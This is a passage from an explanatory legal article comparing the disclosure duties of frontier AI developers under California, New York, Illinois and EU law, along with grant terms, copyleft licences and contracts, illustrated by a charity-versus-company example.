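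A provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. It must give technical information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also keep detailed documentation of the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and the computing power used to train it, all of which OpenAI left out of its public report on GPT-4. The Commission's AI Office can now demand this documentation, but the public cannot.

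The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

A provider of an open-source model does not have to prepare the documentation for officials or for other companies. To qualify, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a laboratory with a leading model cannot reduce its paperwork by publishing the weights. The Commission's guidelines also exclude providers that charge for access to the model.

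The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. This is the strongest power over the technology itself in any of the four laws, but only regulators and the experts they appoint can use it, and they have to protect trade secrets.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
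| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
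| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Exemption for nonprofits | None | None, apart from academic research | None | None |
| Public release of weights | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Research grants

A grant can require more openness than any of these statutes, because the funder can set any terms the recipient will accept. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, requires grantees to make their peer-reviewed articles free to read on the day of publication. It also requires a plan for sharing the data needed to validate their findings, and the approved plan becomes a term of the grant. The Gates Foundation, a private funder, requires its grantees to post articles openly and share the underlying data.

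These grant terms apply to model weights only if the documents are specific enough. The NIH's rule on articles does not require a grantee to write one. If a laboratory publishes a paper about a diagnostic model, other scientists may be unable to check the results without the weights, so one could reasonably argue that the weights count as data. A laboratory that listed the weights in its data-sharing plan would find it hard to refuse to release them.

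The general rules for federal grants allow the government to reproduce, publish or use, for federal purposes, any copyrighted work that a grantee develops with the money, and to authorise others to do the same. The government could therefore use training code that a laboratory developed with a grant, but these rules do not require the laboratory to publish the code.

The funder enforces the terms of a grant, mostly by financial means. A federal agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover costs, end the grant or bar the recipient from future ones. A private funder can sue for breach of contract. Researchers who merely want the data usually have no claim, because they are not parties to the grant. But if a grantee knowingly lied about its compliance to obtain federal money, a private whistleblower could sue for money on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep a share of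 the recovery.

### Copyleft licences

Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a covered program to provide its source code under the same terms. If a laboratory modifies a GPL-licensed training program and sells the result to one hospital, it must offer the hospital the modified source code. The laboratory need not offer the code to anyone else, but the hospital is free to publish it.

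Running a program on one's own computers does not count as distribution under the GPL, so a laboratory can use modified GPL software to train a model and serve it to customers without sharing the code. The GNU Affero General Public License, by contrast, requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the source.

Neither licence ordinarily covers model weights. The current version of the GPL applies to a program's output only if the output contains material under the licence, and weights usually do not contain the training program. Courts have not settled whether a model trained on copyleft code inherits the code's licence. A developer could attach a similar share-alike condition to its weights, but if copyright does not protect them, the developer could enforce the condition only against people who had agreed to it.

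The copyright holder can enforce a copyleft licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. A court can then award damages and forbid further copying. The violator can usually comply by removing the licensed program from its product, so even a successful suit may not make the product's code public.

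The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, sued the television maker Vizio in 2021 to widen the right to enforce these licences. It argued that anyone who buys a device containing GPL software can demand the source code, because the licence exists partly for the buyer's benefit. A California judge allowed the claim to proceed in December 2023. Under that theory, a customer could ask a court to order the release of the code, which would do much more for openness than damages would.

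### Contracts with donors and partners

A donor can make a gift conditional on the release of technology, and a business partner can bargain for technology in a contract. Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models under a licence the two companies agreed to. A hospital that depends on a small laboratory's model might require the laboratory to deposit the weights with an independent agent, who would give them to the hospital if the laboratory closed.

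The parties to such a contract can sue to enforce it, and so can an outsider they clearly meant to benefit. Courts usually award money, but they can order a party to keep its promise when money would not be an adequate substitute. A hospital that could not replace the model would have a good case for getting the weights. It might not be allowed to share them, since these contracts often require secrecy.

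Complying with an AI safety statute does not cancel a promise to a funder to release technology. The duties under SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois are in addition to any others. A laboratory that published a perfect transparency report would still be in breach if it had promised a funder the weights and did not release them.

### A charity and a company with the same model

Suppose a 501(c)(3) laboratory and a for-profit corporation each train the same model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, keep the weights private, and earn $800 million a year by selling access in the three states and the EU. A charity with sales that large might struggle to keep its tax exemption, but this example assumes that the laboratory keeps it. The table shows what each organisation would have to disclose in 2028.

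| Disclosure | Charity | Company | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Yes | Yes | None |
| Illinois audit report | Yes | Yes | None |
| EU training summary and technical documentation | Yes | Yes | None |
| Owners of 5 per cent or more | Probably nobody to list | Yes | Corporate form: the charity has no shareholders |
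| Application for exemption and Form 990 | Yes | No | Tax status |
| Patents, copyrights, processes and formulae | Must make them available to remain exempt as a scientific organisation | No | Tax status, but only as a condition of exemption |
| Data and articles under the same grant | Yes | Yes | None |
| Source code of copyleft programs it distributes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Model weights, under the four AI laws | No | No | None |

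Tax status affects what the public learns about the charity's finances and plans, but each of the four AI laws requires both developers to disclose the same information about their model. If the company were a PBC, it might also have to report on its mission, as OpenAI Group does, because of its corporate form and any agreement with regulators.

When a nonprofit patents an invention made with a federal grant, federal patent law also imposes two terms that don't apply to companies. The nonprofit generally needs the agency's approval to assign the patent to someone else, and it must spend its net royalties on research or education. Neither term requires the nonprofit to publish anything.

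The penalties are also the same for both developers, and they are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine in California is about 0.13 per cent of either developer's annual revenue, and the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $24 million. A developer might pay either fine to protect a model worth billions, but it would still have to disclose, and in the EU the Commission could then restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

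The source of the money could matter more than tax status. The state laws count "gross revenues" without saying whether gifts are included. If the charity had received its $800 million in donations, it could argue that it had no revenue in the ordinary commercial sense and so was not a large developer, although it would report the gifts as revenue on Form 990. A company that had raised $800 million from investors and sold nothing would have a stronger argument, because investment is not revenue. If these arguments succeeded, either one could train a frontier model and have to publish only the basic transparency report.
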